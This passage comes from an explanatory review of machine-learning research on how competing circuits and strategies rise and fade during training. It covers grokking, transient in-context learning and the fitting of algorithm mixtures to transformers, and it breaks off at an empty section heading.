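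Only six of the 200 runs showed a mixture in their test accuracy, but a mixture shows up there only when the two circuits are closely balanced. In the ungrokking runs, the researchers also measured how much each circuit contributed to the correct answer's logit. The ratio of the generalizing circuit's contribution to the memorizing circuit's rose smoothly with dataset size, across six orders of magnitude. Mixtures therefore seem to be much more common than intermediate test scores. The ratio is only approximate, because the method counts some of the memorizing circuit's contribution as the generalizing circuit's.

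The critical size also depends on a network's training history. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums could reach 70% accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept that level with 800 to 1,000. Some of the networks trained from scratch might have improved with more training, but the pattern resembles the hysteresis in Jansen and van der Maas's balance-scale experiment. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

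### What decides whether both survive

Whether the cheapest solution is a mixture depends on how fast a circuit's cost rises as it supplies more of the logit. Suppose that the right answer needs a total logit of 8, of which the memorizing circuit supplies m at a cost of 4m² and the generalizing circuit supplies g at a cost of g². The rule alone would cost 64. But the first small contribution from memorizing costs almost nothing, while the last part of the rule's contribution is expensive. The cheapest split is where a little more of either costs the same:

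8m = 2g, with m + g = 8

This gives m = 1.6 and g = 6.4, with a total penalty of 51.2, so both circuits survive. If the penalties are 4m and g instead, each unit from memorizing adds four times as much penalty as a unit from the rule, so the total is lowest at g = 8 and m = 0.

Varma and colleagues' theory covers both cases. In it, a circuit of strength w costs

P² · w^(2/κ)

Here P is the weight norm that the circuit needs at strength 1, and κ (kappa) describes how fast its logits grow with its weights. Doubling all its weights multiplies its logits by 2^κ. In a simple network, κ is the number of layers. With one layer, doubling the weights doubles the logits but quadruples the sum of squared weights, so that sum grows with the square of the logits. With two layers, both quadruple, so the sum grows in proportion to the logits. In the example, P is 2 for memorizing and 1 for the rule.

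Varma and colleagues proved that if κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit survives in the optimal solution.

| κ | Total cost | Memorizing, m | Generalizing, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4m² + g² | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 1.2 (used in their simulation) | 4m^1.67 + g^1.67 | 0.89 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 4m^1.33 + g^1.33 | 0.12 | 7.88 |
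| 2 | 4m + g | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 4m^0.67 + g^0.67 | 0 | 8 |

When κ is above 2, a network may also get stuck with the circuit that has the higher weight-decay penalty. In the last row, the penalty is 16 for memorizing alone and 4 for the rule alone. But if a network starts with m = 8 and shifts 0.1 to the rule, its penalty rises to about 16.08, so small steps don't lead it towards the rule.

The formula, taken literally, predicts that only one circuit will survive in a transformer, because a transformer multiplies more than two layers of weights together. But Varma and colleagues found mixtures. This may be because the proof assumes that both circuits produce identical logits on every training example. If memorizing takes relatively small weights for some sums and applying the rule does for others, keeping both can be more efficient. The theory also relies on weight decay, although grokking sometimes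 happens without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits in a similar way.

The strength of weight decay affects whether training reaches the more efficient circuit, even if it doesn't change which circuit that is. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained very small networks on addition modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20% of runs grokked. The share rose to 27% with weight decay of 0.01 and 90% with 0.1, but fell to zero with 1.0, where the networks learned almost nothing.

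The amount of training data affects how soon a network generalizes. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) fitted a formula to 384 configurations of small networks learning modular arithmetic. According to the formula, a network generalizes about four times sooner with twice the data, but only about 1.2 times sooner with twice the width. This fits the efficiency account, in which memorizing becomes less efficient with every extra example.

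### A sparse circuit and a dense one

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for competing circuits among the 1,000 hidden neurons of a network. The network was trained to determine whether three particular digits in a 40-digit binary input contained an odd number of 1s. At various points in training, the researchers removed neurons, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, to find the smallest group that gave the same predictions as the whole network.

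Before the network grokked, it needed a large share of its neurons. When test accuracy jumped, the number it needed fell by orders of magnitude, and in five runs it ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of the three digits its own neuron, and Merrill and colleagues worked out a six-neuron solution, so they suspect the networks use something similar. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the runs reached it.

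Until shortly before the jump, the neurons of the final sparse circuit had weights no larger on average than those of the other neurons. Their weights then grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights shrank. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a sudden switch, which is closer to discrete replacement than the gradual change over 8,000 epochs in Nanda's network. Part of the suddenness may come from the measurement, which counts a neuron only if removing it changes a prediction. The dense group's influence could therefore shrink gradually while its neurons stopped counting almost all at once. But the rapid growth in the sparse circuit's weights doesn't depend on that count.

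The dense group may also do more than memorize, since what looks like one memorizing strategy can contain several. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition and division. Before grokking, only those learning addition scored above chance on new examples. Their scores matched the share of new sums that a network could solve by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer. If half of all pairs are in the training set, this trick solves about half of the rest. In a study by He and colleagues, memorizing itself happened in stages. The network first learned sums that appeared in the training set in both orders, while its accuracy on the other training sums fell to zero. It memorized those only later.

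### When the circuits have different work to do

In these experiments, the rule could replace the memorized answers because both gave the same results on the training data. The rule can't reproduce the falsified answers that Doshi and colleagues used, so it couldn't replace memorizing them. Without weight decay, their network kept both circuits.

With weight decay, the memorizing circuit survives only if it lowers the loss by more than its weights add to the weight penalty. Even the networks that eventually lost this circuit first learned to solve new sums while still reproducing the false answers, and stopped reproducing them only in a separate, sudden step. With 35% of the answers falsified, training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65%. With very strong weight decay, the network then lost the rule too, because its weights shrank almost to zero.

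Weight decay shifted the balance of neurons from memorizing to wave-like ones, as did dropout, which randomly switches neurons off. Doshi and colleagues argue that dropout has this effect because several neurons share each frequency, so the rule can survive the loss of any one of them, whereas memorized answers have no such backup. Dropout worked less well in a transformer and a deeper network, where it mostly prevented both memorizing and generalizing.

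*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* gives an exact theory of when one network can both learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it. Each training label follows the rule with probability 1 − ε and is random otherwise, and the models are simple ones that combine a fixed set of features. With almost no regularization, all the nonlinear models can store every random label. Whether this interferes with learning the rule depends on the features. With some sets of features, the models still learn the rule as well as they possibly could. With others, the regularization that is best for the rule makes them forget random labels. In an experiment with images, deep networks that learned their own features had a much milder trade-off.

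### Competition within the rule

The generalizing circuit in modular addition is itself the result of a competition. Ding and colleagues studied networks that added numbers modulo 59 and could arrange them in 29 circles, one for each frequency. All 29 were weakly present in the random starting weights, but only three to five usually survived. Circles with a stronger starting signal survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers made one circle much stronger than the rest at the start, it survived almost every time.

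The trained network also needs several of its surviving circles together to do the task. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle, the network could not do the task. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. In another experiment, they erased every circle but the strongest before training, and the network formed new ones and ended with four. When they kept the two strongest, the network did the task with just those two. When they kept two chosen at random, those were not enough, and at least three circles survived.

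Weight decay limits how many circles a network can keep. Without it, all the circles survived and the network failed to generalize. As weight decay increased from zero, the number of surviving circles gradually fell. Networks that used more numbers to represent each input kept more circles.

Whether the circles appear to compete or coexist also depends on whether one looks at single neurons or the whole network. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Within each neuron, all the frequencies grew at first. One then outgrew the rest, usually one that had started out strong and with well-matched offsets in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Different frequencies dominated different neurons, so the network as a whole kept all 11.

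*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examined when a generalizing circuit becomes concentrated in fewer neurons. In networks trained to add modulo 31, this happened during the delay before grokking, while the rule was forming, rather than in a later cleanup. The study also shows how the optimizer can intensify the competition. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales updates so that even weak learning signals produce steps of normal size. The version used here also rescales weight decay, so when a neuron's learning signal is weak, most of each step goes toward shrinking its weights.

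### When memorizing is the slower strategy

Varma's theory assumes that networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorize, but whether they do depends on their size. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime number. They measured how long each size took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorize an equally large set of random answers. Small networks learned the rule first and generalized without delay, even when they were large enough to memorize the whole training set. Larger networks memorized first and then grokked. Networks learned the rule and memorized faster as they grew, but memorizing sped up more.

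The time needed to memorize depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's storage capacity that the answers would fill:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1f)

A network takes about 3,100 epochs if the answers fill half of its capacity, but only about 37 if they fill a tenth.

For ten primes between 97 and 139, Song and Ye compared the network size at which memorizing became faster than learning the rule with the size from which all ten random seeds grokked. The two sizes ranked the primes in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.988), although consistent grokking typically began at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted. Larger primes mean more training data, which slows memorizing. Their formulas implied that for primes above about 168, memorizing would never be faster, so no network would grok consistently. They found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197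 or 199.

Efficiency may therefore determine which circuit a network ends up with, while speed determines whether the other one dominates first. A small network that learns the rule straight away may never show a wave of memorizing. Song and Ye could not fully separate memorizing from learning the rule, though, because a network may do both at once.

### Grokking without a new way of reasoning

On some tasks, a rule needs memorized facts and so cannot replace them. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example "When was Barack's wife born?" To answer, a model must recall that his wife is Michelle, then recall when Michelle was born. They trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts of this kind and on two-step questions that combined them. The two-step training questions left out 5% of the facts, which the test questions required. The transformers reused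 the same weights in successive layers, which lets them look up the second fact in the same way as the first.

The networks fitted their training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, their middle layers came to represent the linking person (Michelle in the example) on the test questions too. Their accuracy on those questions levelled off only after a million steps. When the researchers added training questions that used the left-out facts in both positions, the networks reached the same result within 300,000 steps, and their middle layers again represented the linking person.

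The researchers conclude that the network had already developed this path early in training for the other facts, and that grokking gradually connected the remaining facts to it. This is closer to accumulation than to replacement, since the network keeps its memorized facts and learns to use more of them. The evidence for a shared path is indirect, because the researchers could read the linking person from the middle layers but did not remove that information to check whether the answers depended on it.

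They also produced a late rise in test accuracy in networks without this path, by adding questions that used the left-out facts only in the second step. The curve looked like grokking, but the middle layers did not represent the linking person. After further training on new facts, these networks could not combine the new facts with old ones. Networks with the path could, but only when the new fact came first.

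## 2022 to 2025: In-context learning that appears and then fades

In-context learning can develop in the opposite direction to grokking. Some transformers start by looking up the answer among the examples in the prompt, which also works for new material. Later they rely on answers stored in their weights, which researchers call in-weights learning.

### Which training data favour the prompt

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn 20 times. Every prompt contained eight images, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth image for the network to label. In most experiments, a character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the label. In "bursty" prompts, the ninth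 character also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could instead copy the label from the prompt.

Two tests separated the strategies. One used new characters and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each prompt, so the model could get the answer only from the prompt. In the other, the model had to label a familiar character that was missing from the prompt's examples, so the answer had to come from its weights.

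Networks did better on the first test and worse on the second when more of the training prompts were bursty and when there were more characters, each appearing less often. More varied drawings of each character had the same effect, apparently because they interfered with memorizing more than with copying. In-context learning also improved when a character's label could change from one prompt to the next. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never learned in context from the same data.

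Most networks did well on only one of the tests, but they could do well on both when some characters were much more common than others. In a Zipf distribution, the xth most common character has a frequency proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 1 and there are 12,800 characters, the ten most common ones make up about 29% of the data. Networks trained on such data memorized those ten and still used the prompt for new characters. If α is 2, the top ten make up 94%, so learning to use the prompt helps little during training. For words in natural languages, α is about 1.

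### Longer training

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. By then some networks had begun to rely less on the prompt and more on their weights, but those trained only on bursty prompts showed no sign of this. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained such networks for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked sometime after step 500,000 and then faded, even though copying from the prompt would have solved every training example. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a researcher who watched only the loss would have missed the change.

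In-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks and with more characters, but making the network deeper had no consistent effect. A Zipf distribution with α = 1 delayed the peak of in-context learning, and with α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with the vectors that LLaMA language models use to represent words, and in-context learning faded on all eight datasets built this way.

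A penalty on the squared weights, which works much like weight decay, seemed to stop in-context learning from fading. In some of those runs, in-weights learning faded instead. The researchers infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights, which would make this the same competition over efficiency that Varma and colleagues described for grokking. A penalty on the attention layers alone didn't help, but a penalty on the layers of neurons between them did. Other research suggests that those layers store memorized facts, so this is some evidence that in-weights learning was displacing in-context learning.

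It remained unclear what replaced in-context learning as it faded, because accuracy on the in-weights test rose only slightly. It was also unclear why in-context learning appeared at all if further training would remove it.

### Four tests

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall in a network small enough to analyze in detail, a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. They rotated and mirrored the Omniglot characters to get 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each. Each prompt had two labelled images and a query image, and one of the labelled images always showed the same character as the query.

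Suppose character X always has the label 24 in training and character Y always has 25. The table shows the answer each of three strategies would produce when the query is X. "Guess" means the strategy gives no reason to choose one of the prompt's labels over the other, or cannot produce the right label.

| Data | Labelled images in the prompt | Copying from the prompt | Memorized label alone | Memorized label, if it is in the prompt |
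|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| In-context test | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | Guess | Guess |
| In-weights test | A 3, B 7 | Guess | 24 | Guess |
| Hybrid test | A 24, B 7 | Guess | 24 | 24 |
| Flip test | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The network ended with the strategy in the last column. It chose the right label on 98.7% of hybrid prompts, where guessing between the two labels would score 50%. On the in-weights test it reached only 0.08%, even in a run 16 times as long, compared with the 0.008% expected from guessing among 12,800 labels. The memorized pairings were useful almost only when the right label was in the prompt. This fits the training data, in which one of the two labels in the prompt was always right. Singh and colleagues call the strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

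The Flip test puts the two strategies in conflict. The researchers scored it by how often the network gave the label from the prompt, so 100% means that in-context learning always determines the answer and 0% means that the hybrid always does. A score of 50% can mean that the two are evenly matched, but an untrained network that guesses also scores 50%. The other tests distinguish these cases, because only in-context learning helps on the in-context test and only the hybrid helps on the hybrid test.

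Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use both strategies. Over that period, the Flip score fell from its peak, where in-context learning dominated, through 50% and towards zero. If the queries were spread evenly, the network had seen each character as a query about 230 times at the start and about 1,560 times at the end.

Like accuracy, the Flip score shows which strategy wins but not by how much. Later studies estimated the contribution of each strategy more directly.

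### One second layer for both strategies

In-context learning here relied on an induction head in the second layer. The hybrid used the same second layer with a different first layer. Take the Flip prompt again, in which X has the label 25 and Y has 24:

- **In-context learning:** first-layer heads copy information about each image into the position after it, so the position of 25 carries information about X. The second layer looks for a match with the query, finds it there and copies 25.
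- **Hybrid:** at each label, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the image before it. The position of 24 then seems to carry information about the character that 24 normally labels, which is X. The second layer finds its match there and copies 24.

The researchers could not directly confirm that the first layer turns a label into something like a typical image of its character. If it does, that would explain how the same second layer can serve both strategies, since in each case it would compare the query with information about an image.

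They got stronger evidence that the second layer stayed the same by swapping weights between checkpoints of one run. First, they put the second layer and output weights from the end of training into every earlier checkpoint. Apart from an initial flat stretch, the altered networks scored almost the same as the originals on all the tests. So the second layer of a network that no longer learned in context could still support in-context learning when combined with a first layer from earlier in training.

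They then did the reverse, fixing the first layer as it was at a chosen checkpoint and combining it with second layers from later in training. The scores hardly changed from their level at that checkpoint, whether in-context learning or the hybrid was dominant then. The switch therefore came from changes in the first layer.

On Flip prompts, the second-layer heads first attended mostly to the label that in-context learning would choose and later to the other one. Their attention shifted because the information reaching them had changed, not because their function had, so attention patterns alone could have misled the researchers.

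A network with only one layer learned the hybrid just as well, so the hybrid doesn't require two layers. In the two-layer network, however, accuracy on the hybrid test fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when the researchers removed the first layer's influence on what the second layer compares with the query.

### Help from a later strategy

To find out why in-context learning appears at all, Singh and colleagues trained a network on prompts with reshuffled labels, which only in-context learning can solve. This removed the rival strategy, but for a long time the network did no better than guessing between the two labels in the prompt. When they gave it the trained second layer from the normal run and kept that layer fixed, it learned quickly.

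But that layer had been part of an in-context learner earlier in its training, which might be why it helped. They therefore trained another network only on prompts of the hybrid type, where copying the label of a matching image is impossible, and borrowed its second layer at various points in training. Layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences enabled in-context learning. Those taken earlier didn't, nor did those taken later, probably because the later ones had become too specialized.

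So a half-formed hybrid can supply a part that in-context learning needs. It is less clear whether the hybrid does this first in normal training, where both strategies were working from about 3 million sequences, well before the hybrid-only run had produced a usable second layer. The two runs used different data, so their timings needn't match, but it seems more likely that both strategies shaped the second layer together than that the hybrid built it alone.

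The hybrid could develop without in-context learning. When the researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, in-context learning never appeared, and the hybrid developed much as usual. To test whether in-context learning appears because the random starting weights happen to contain most of its circuit, they disabled the three first-layer heads it had relied on and retrained the network from the same starting point. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later, and took somewhat longer to fade.

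Timing matters too. When the researchers switched the hybrid-only network to normal training data early on, in-context learning rose and then faded. When they switched it late, in-context learning never appeared. They borrowed a word from game theory for this mixture of cooperation and competition, "coopetition", and concluded that a passing strategy must meet three conditions:

- It is useful, because it lowers the loss on the training data.
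- It is on the way, meaning close to the path that leads to the final strategy.
- It is fast enough to form before the final strategy is complete.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) suggests one reason the final strategy can be slow to develop. While in-context learning gives the right answers, the network makes few errors that would change its weights, so in-weights learning slows. The paper compares this to human learning, in which working memory helps people learn simple rules faster but retain them less well.

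Learning one strategy doesn't always help a network learn another. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a two-layer transformer could complete some pairs of tokens from memory but needed the prompt for rare ones. Its induction head formed later than it would have if every pair had been rare. The paper describes what the network learned as three directions in its weights for in-context learning and a separate one for the memorized pairs, so the two strategies may have shared too little to help each other.

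### A toy model

Singh and colleagues summarized their explanation in a model with four vectors: a, b, c and d. The vector a stands for the first-layer part of in-context learning, d for the first-layer part of the hybrid, and b and c for the second layer that both use. If each vector is a single number with a target of 1, the loss is

loss = ((1 − abc)² + μ) · (1 − dbc)² + α · a²d²

The first bracket is small when in-context learning works and the second when the hybrid works. Because they are multiplied, either strategy can bring the loss down. The constant μ ensures that some loss remains if only in-context learning works, and α penalises the network for keeping both first-layer parts. With μ and α both at 0.1, as in the researchers' simulations, the loss is as follows:

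| State | a | b and c | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In-context learning removes most of the loss, but the network can still improve. Raising d from 0 to 0.5 halves the loss to 0.05. With d at 0.5, lowering a reduces the loss further, and training can keep lowering it in small steps until a is 0 and d is 1. In the full model, a has 20 numbers and d has 160, so d is slower to learn and in-context learning appears first.

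The simulations also had an unexpected result: the hybrid got slightly worse for a while just as in-context learning was nearly complete. The researchers then found the same dip in the real network, which supports the model, though they don't fully understand the dip. They built the competition and the hybrid's final advantage into the formula, so the model shows that these assumptions are enough to make a strategy rise and fade, but it doesn't explain where the competition and the advantage come from.

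If μ is 0, in-context learning alone brings the loss to zero, and nothing pushes d upwards. In the simulations, the faster strategy then stayed dominant permanently. To test this in a real network, the researchers needed to remove whatever made in-context learning slightly worse than the hybrid. They suspected it was worse because it has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, whereas the hybrid matches the query with a label that never varies. So they made the matching image in the prompt identical to the query.

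In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of decline when the experiment was repeated with the 12-layer design from 2023. The evidence from the larger network is weaker, because in-context learning had not completely faded in the comparison run either.

### How well overlapping waves fit

Two strategies coexisted for a long stretch of training while the balance between them shifted, much as Siegler described in children. When the researchers added layers of neurons and used only five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and later came back.

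The gradual shift could still consist of many abrupt ones. The Flip score averages over 12,800 characters, so it would fall smoothly even if the network switched abruptly for one character after another, like the children in Boom's example. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a reason to expect the switch to come at different times for different characters. In its theory, a model uses whichever strategy has the lower expected error on a given input, and in-weights predictions improve with the number of examples of that input. Plotting the Flip score separately for each character would show how much of the overlap occurs within individual characters.

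Parts that strategies share are harder to reconcile with the overlapping-waves view. A plot of strategy shares has a separate curve for each strategy, but both strategies in this network use the second layer. Ablating that layer late in training would disable both, so it couldn't show whether the older strategy had survived. The first layer changed function, which resembles replacement, while the second layer kept its function.

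Children's strategies also share parts, since counting from one and counting up both involve counting. In SCADS, though, practice with an old strategy leads to a new one. Siegler's theory has no equivalent of what happens in Singh's network, where the strategy that dominates at the end helps create the one that dominates first.

These results come from one small set-up with only two strategies. Changing the random seed changed the timing but not the pattern. But in-context learning never appeared in the two-layer network with either of two other standard ways of encoding positions, or with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each.

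### Other causes, and language models

In-context learning can also fade without two competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied prompts of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, drawn during training from a limited set. The best solution for the training data is to identify which of those rules applies. A more general solution estimates the rule from the pairs, so it works for any linear rule.

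Their main analysis concerns kernel machines, which combine fixed features and can't develop circuits. These models first learn the simplest parts of the memorizing solution, which together nearly match the general solution, so they do well on new rules partway through training. They then accumulate finer details that pull their answers towards the training rules, so the earlier ability seems to disappear even though the models keep what they learned first.

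Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 rules. According to their theory, a model uses statistical irregularities in the set of rules to memorize it. When they adjusted the set to remove one of these irregularities, the transformers still worked on new rules at the end of training. Removing only part of that irregularity delayed the decline in performance on new rules but didn't prevent it. The theory covers a different task and doesn't account for the first-layer switch that Singh and colleagues demonstrated by swapping weights. But it means that a curve that rises and falls doesn't by itself establish that one circuit displaced another.

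Researchers have seen a narrower ability fade in real language models. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) examined checkpoints of several BERT models, using sentences such as "The dog is happy" with the noun and adjective replaced by random vectors. Early in training, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal representations which vector stood in the noun's place. By the end of training, it did no better than chance. When real words were in the wrong places, as in "The happy is dog", the representations came to reflect a word's usual class more than its position. The ability to handle random vectors also faded in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next token.

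The classifier shows what information is available in the model, not whether the model uses it. Random vectors may also become harder to handle just because training makes the vectors of real words less like them. The result also doesn't mean that language models lose in-context learning in general, since large ones clearly use both the prompt and memorized facts. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the many rare words in natural language may delay the fading.

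Anand and colleagues also found a way to keep both strategies in small models. During the first part of training, they repeatedly reset the vectors that represent words, so the models could not rely on what they had memorized about those words. They then let training continue normally. The resulting models used memorized word classes for common words and sentence position for rare and new ones. A penalty on large weights did not have this effect.

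## 2024 to 2026: Measuring how much each algorithm contributes during training

Several research groups estimated each strategy's share directly. They wrote down the algorithms a network might use, then compared each algorithm's predictions with the network's at every checkpoint.

### Four ways to continue a sequence

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves among a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain in the study had ten states and its own random table of probabilities. The researchers drew between 4 and 2,048 chains before training, then generated new sequences from them at every step. The network could memorize the chains, even though it almost never saw the same sequence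 twice.

Such a network can predict the next state by retrieval or by inference. In retrieval, it works out which training chain probably produced the sequence and uses that chain's stored probabilities. In inference, it estimates the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either method can rely on how often single states occur or on how often one state follows another, so there are four algorithms in total.

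An invented example with two states, A and B, and two training chains shows how they differ. In chain 1, the next state is A 80% of the time after an A and 40% of the time after a B. In chain 2, it is A 20% of the time after an A and 80% of the time after a B. The sequence so far is A A B A A B A A B A.

| Algorithm | Reasoning | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state inference | 7 of the 10 states are A | 0.70 |
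| Pair inference | A followed A in 3 of 6 cases | 0.50 |
| Single-state retrieval | 7 As and 3 Bs point to chain 1 (69% likely) | 0.61 |
| Pair retrieval | The pairs point to chain 2 (89% likely) | 0.27 |

Retrieval averages the chains' stored probabilities, weighted by how likely each chain is, so single-state retrieval gives 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.61. Of the four algorithms, pair retrieval is the best on the training chains and pair inference is the best on new chains, for which the network has stored nothing.

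### Fitting a mixture to the network's predictions

To estimate the shares, Park and colleagues looked for the weighted average of the four algorithms that came closest to the network's own predictions. For each checkpoint, they chose the weights w that minimise the average of

(p_network − Σ w_a · p_a)²

where p_network is the network's predicted probability, p_a is the prediction of algorithm a, no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. They call this linear interpolation of algorithms.

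A single sequence isn't enough to determine the weights. In the example above, a network that gives A a probability of 0.38 could be an even mixture of pair inference and pair retrieval, or 27% single-state inference and 73% pair retrieval. These mixtures give different predictions on other sequences, so the weights have to be fit to many sequences.

With 64 training chains, single-state inference dominated at first. At around step 600, pair inference took over and the error on the training chains dropped sharply. After about 1,000 of the run's roughly 108,000 steps, the weight began to shift gradually from pair inference to pair retrieval, while the training loss declined slowly and smoothly.

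On new chains, however, the error rose again. The weights predicted this rise even though the researchers had fitted them only to sequences from training chains. In one demonstration, they gave a network the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, which its training chains would hardly ever produce. While pair inference dominated, the network continued the pattern perfectly. Once pair retrieval had taken over, it followed the most similar training chain instead and got only a third of the states right.

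However, the weights always slightly underestimated the network's performance on new chains. Park and colleagues suggest that pair retrieval develops on top of pair inference and that familiar sequences trigger retrieval more strongly. If so, each algorithm's share depends on the input, and one set of weights per checkpoint is only an average.

The order of the algorithms can also vary. With 128 chains and a different positional encoding, the network relied on single-state retrieval for a long time before either pair algorithm gained much weight.

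The researchers added four arbitrary candidates, such as always predicting state 0, and these received almost no weight. This suggests that the method would not find a neat succession of algorithms whatever candidates it was given, but arbitrary candidates are easy to reject. Another retrieval algorithm, whose predictions resembled single-state inference, received a small share of the weight when they added it, so weight can shift between similar candidates.

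### A formula for the shares

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict each algorithm's share from the amount of training and the number of training tasks. They compared transformers with two ideal predictors on three kinds of problem: predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, estimating a linear rule from examples, and labelling items. The memorizing predictor, M, bases its predictions on only the tasks that occurred in training, while the generalizing predictor, G, uses every task that could have been drawn.

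Their formula treats the network's behaviour as a weighted average of the two:

prediction = σ(η) · M + (1 − σ(η)) · G

Here σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) is the memorizing share, and η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, so the first term is the evidence for memorizing that has built up so far. The second term is a penalty for complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, and the memorizing predictor's data include every training task. ΔK^β is a constant times the difference between the two complexities after each is raised to the power β. Fitting the formula to real networks gives α, β and γ.

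For illustration, suppose that η = 0.02√N − 4:

| Training steps, N | η | Memorizing share | Generalizing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The network starts with the simpler predictor and shifts to the more accurate one as evidence accumulates. More training tasks make memorizing more complex and reduce its accuracy advantage. If the complexity penalty doubles from 4 to 8, the halfway point of the transition moves from 40,000 steps to 160,000. If the accuracy advantage also halves, it moves to 640,000.

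The same formula can describe a slow wave or something close to a replacement, depending on its constants. With η = 0.1√N − 20, the halfway point is still at 40,000 steps, but the memorizing share rises from 0.12 to 0.88 in 16,000 steps instead of 80,000. Similarly, in Boom's growth model for children, the fitted thresholds determined whether the curves looked like waves or a staircase.

For each of 72 combinations of problem, network width, prompt length and task size, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted just three parameters across checkpoints from 11 training runs. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs for linear rules. Agreement was 0.92 for labelling, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. The memorizing share correlated at 0.98 or more with a direct measure of how much closer the network's outputs were to M than to G. This correlation is stronger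 evidence for the shares, because the researchers had not fitted the formula to that measure.

The researchers also predicted that the time before memorizing takes over would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. It did, although the last two changeovers they observed came later than the formula predicted. The formula doesn't cover the earliest part of training, when other simple predictors can describe the network better, and they applied it only to sequences from the training tasks. Wider networks memorized more, and fitting the formula to them gave a lower β. Because β is fitted, this describes the effect of width but doesn't explain it.

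Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) reached a similar explanation in a different way in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their transformers also learned to estimate linear rules from examples. By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 rules behaved like the memorizing predictor, while those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule. Networks trained on 182 or 256 rules ended in between.

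When the researchers plotted how the networks' predictions changed during training, the predictions of networks trained on intermediate numbers of rules moved first towards ridge regression and then towards memorization. This doesn't establish that the networks adopted one algorithm and then the other, because the plot's two dimensions captured only 27.5% of the variation in the predictions. Carroll and colleagues also caution that the networks may not faithfully implement either ideal predictor.

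Carroll and colleagues measure complexity by how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They borrow a theory of statistical inference, not of training. In it, a lower loss counts in proportion to the number of examples, n, while extra complexity counts only in proportion to log n, so a more accurate solution should always prevail eventually. Yet with 362 rules or more, their networks never left ridge regression, and they could not say why. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on very many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorizing. The trade-off also predicts a move from simpler to more complex solutions, whereas in grokking the later solution is the simpler one, so Carroll and colleagues would need the smaller terms in the theory to explain it.

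### Circuits that race each other

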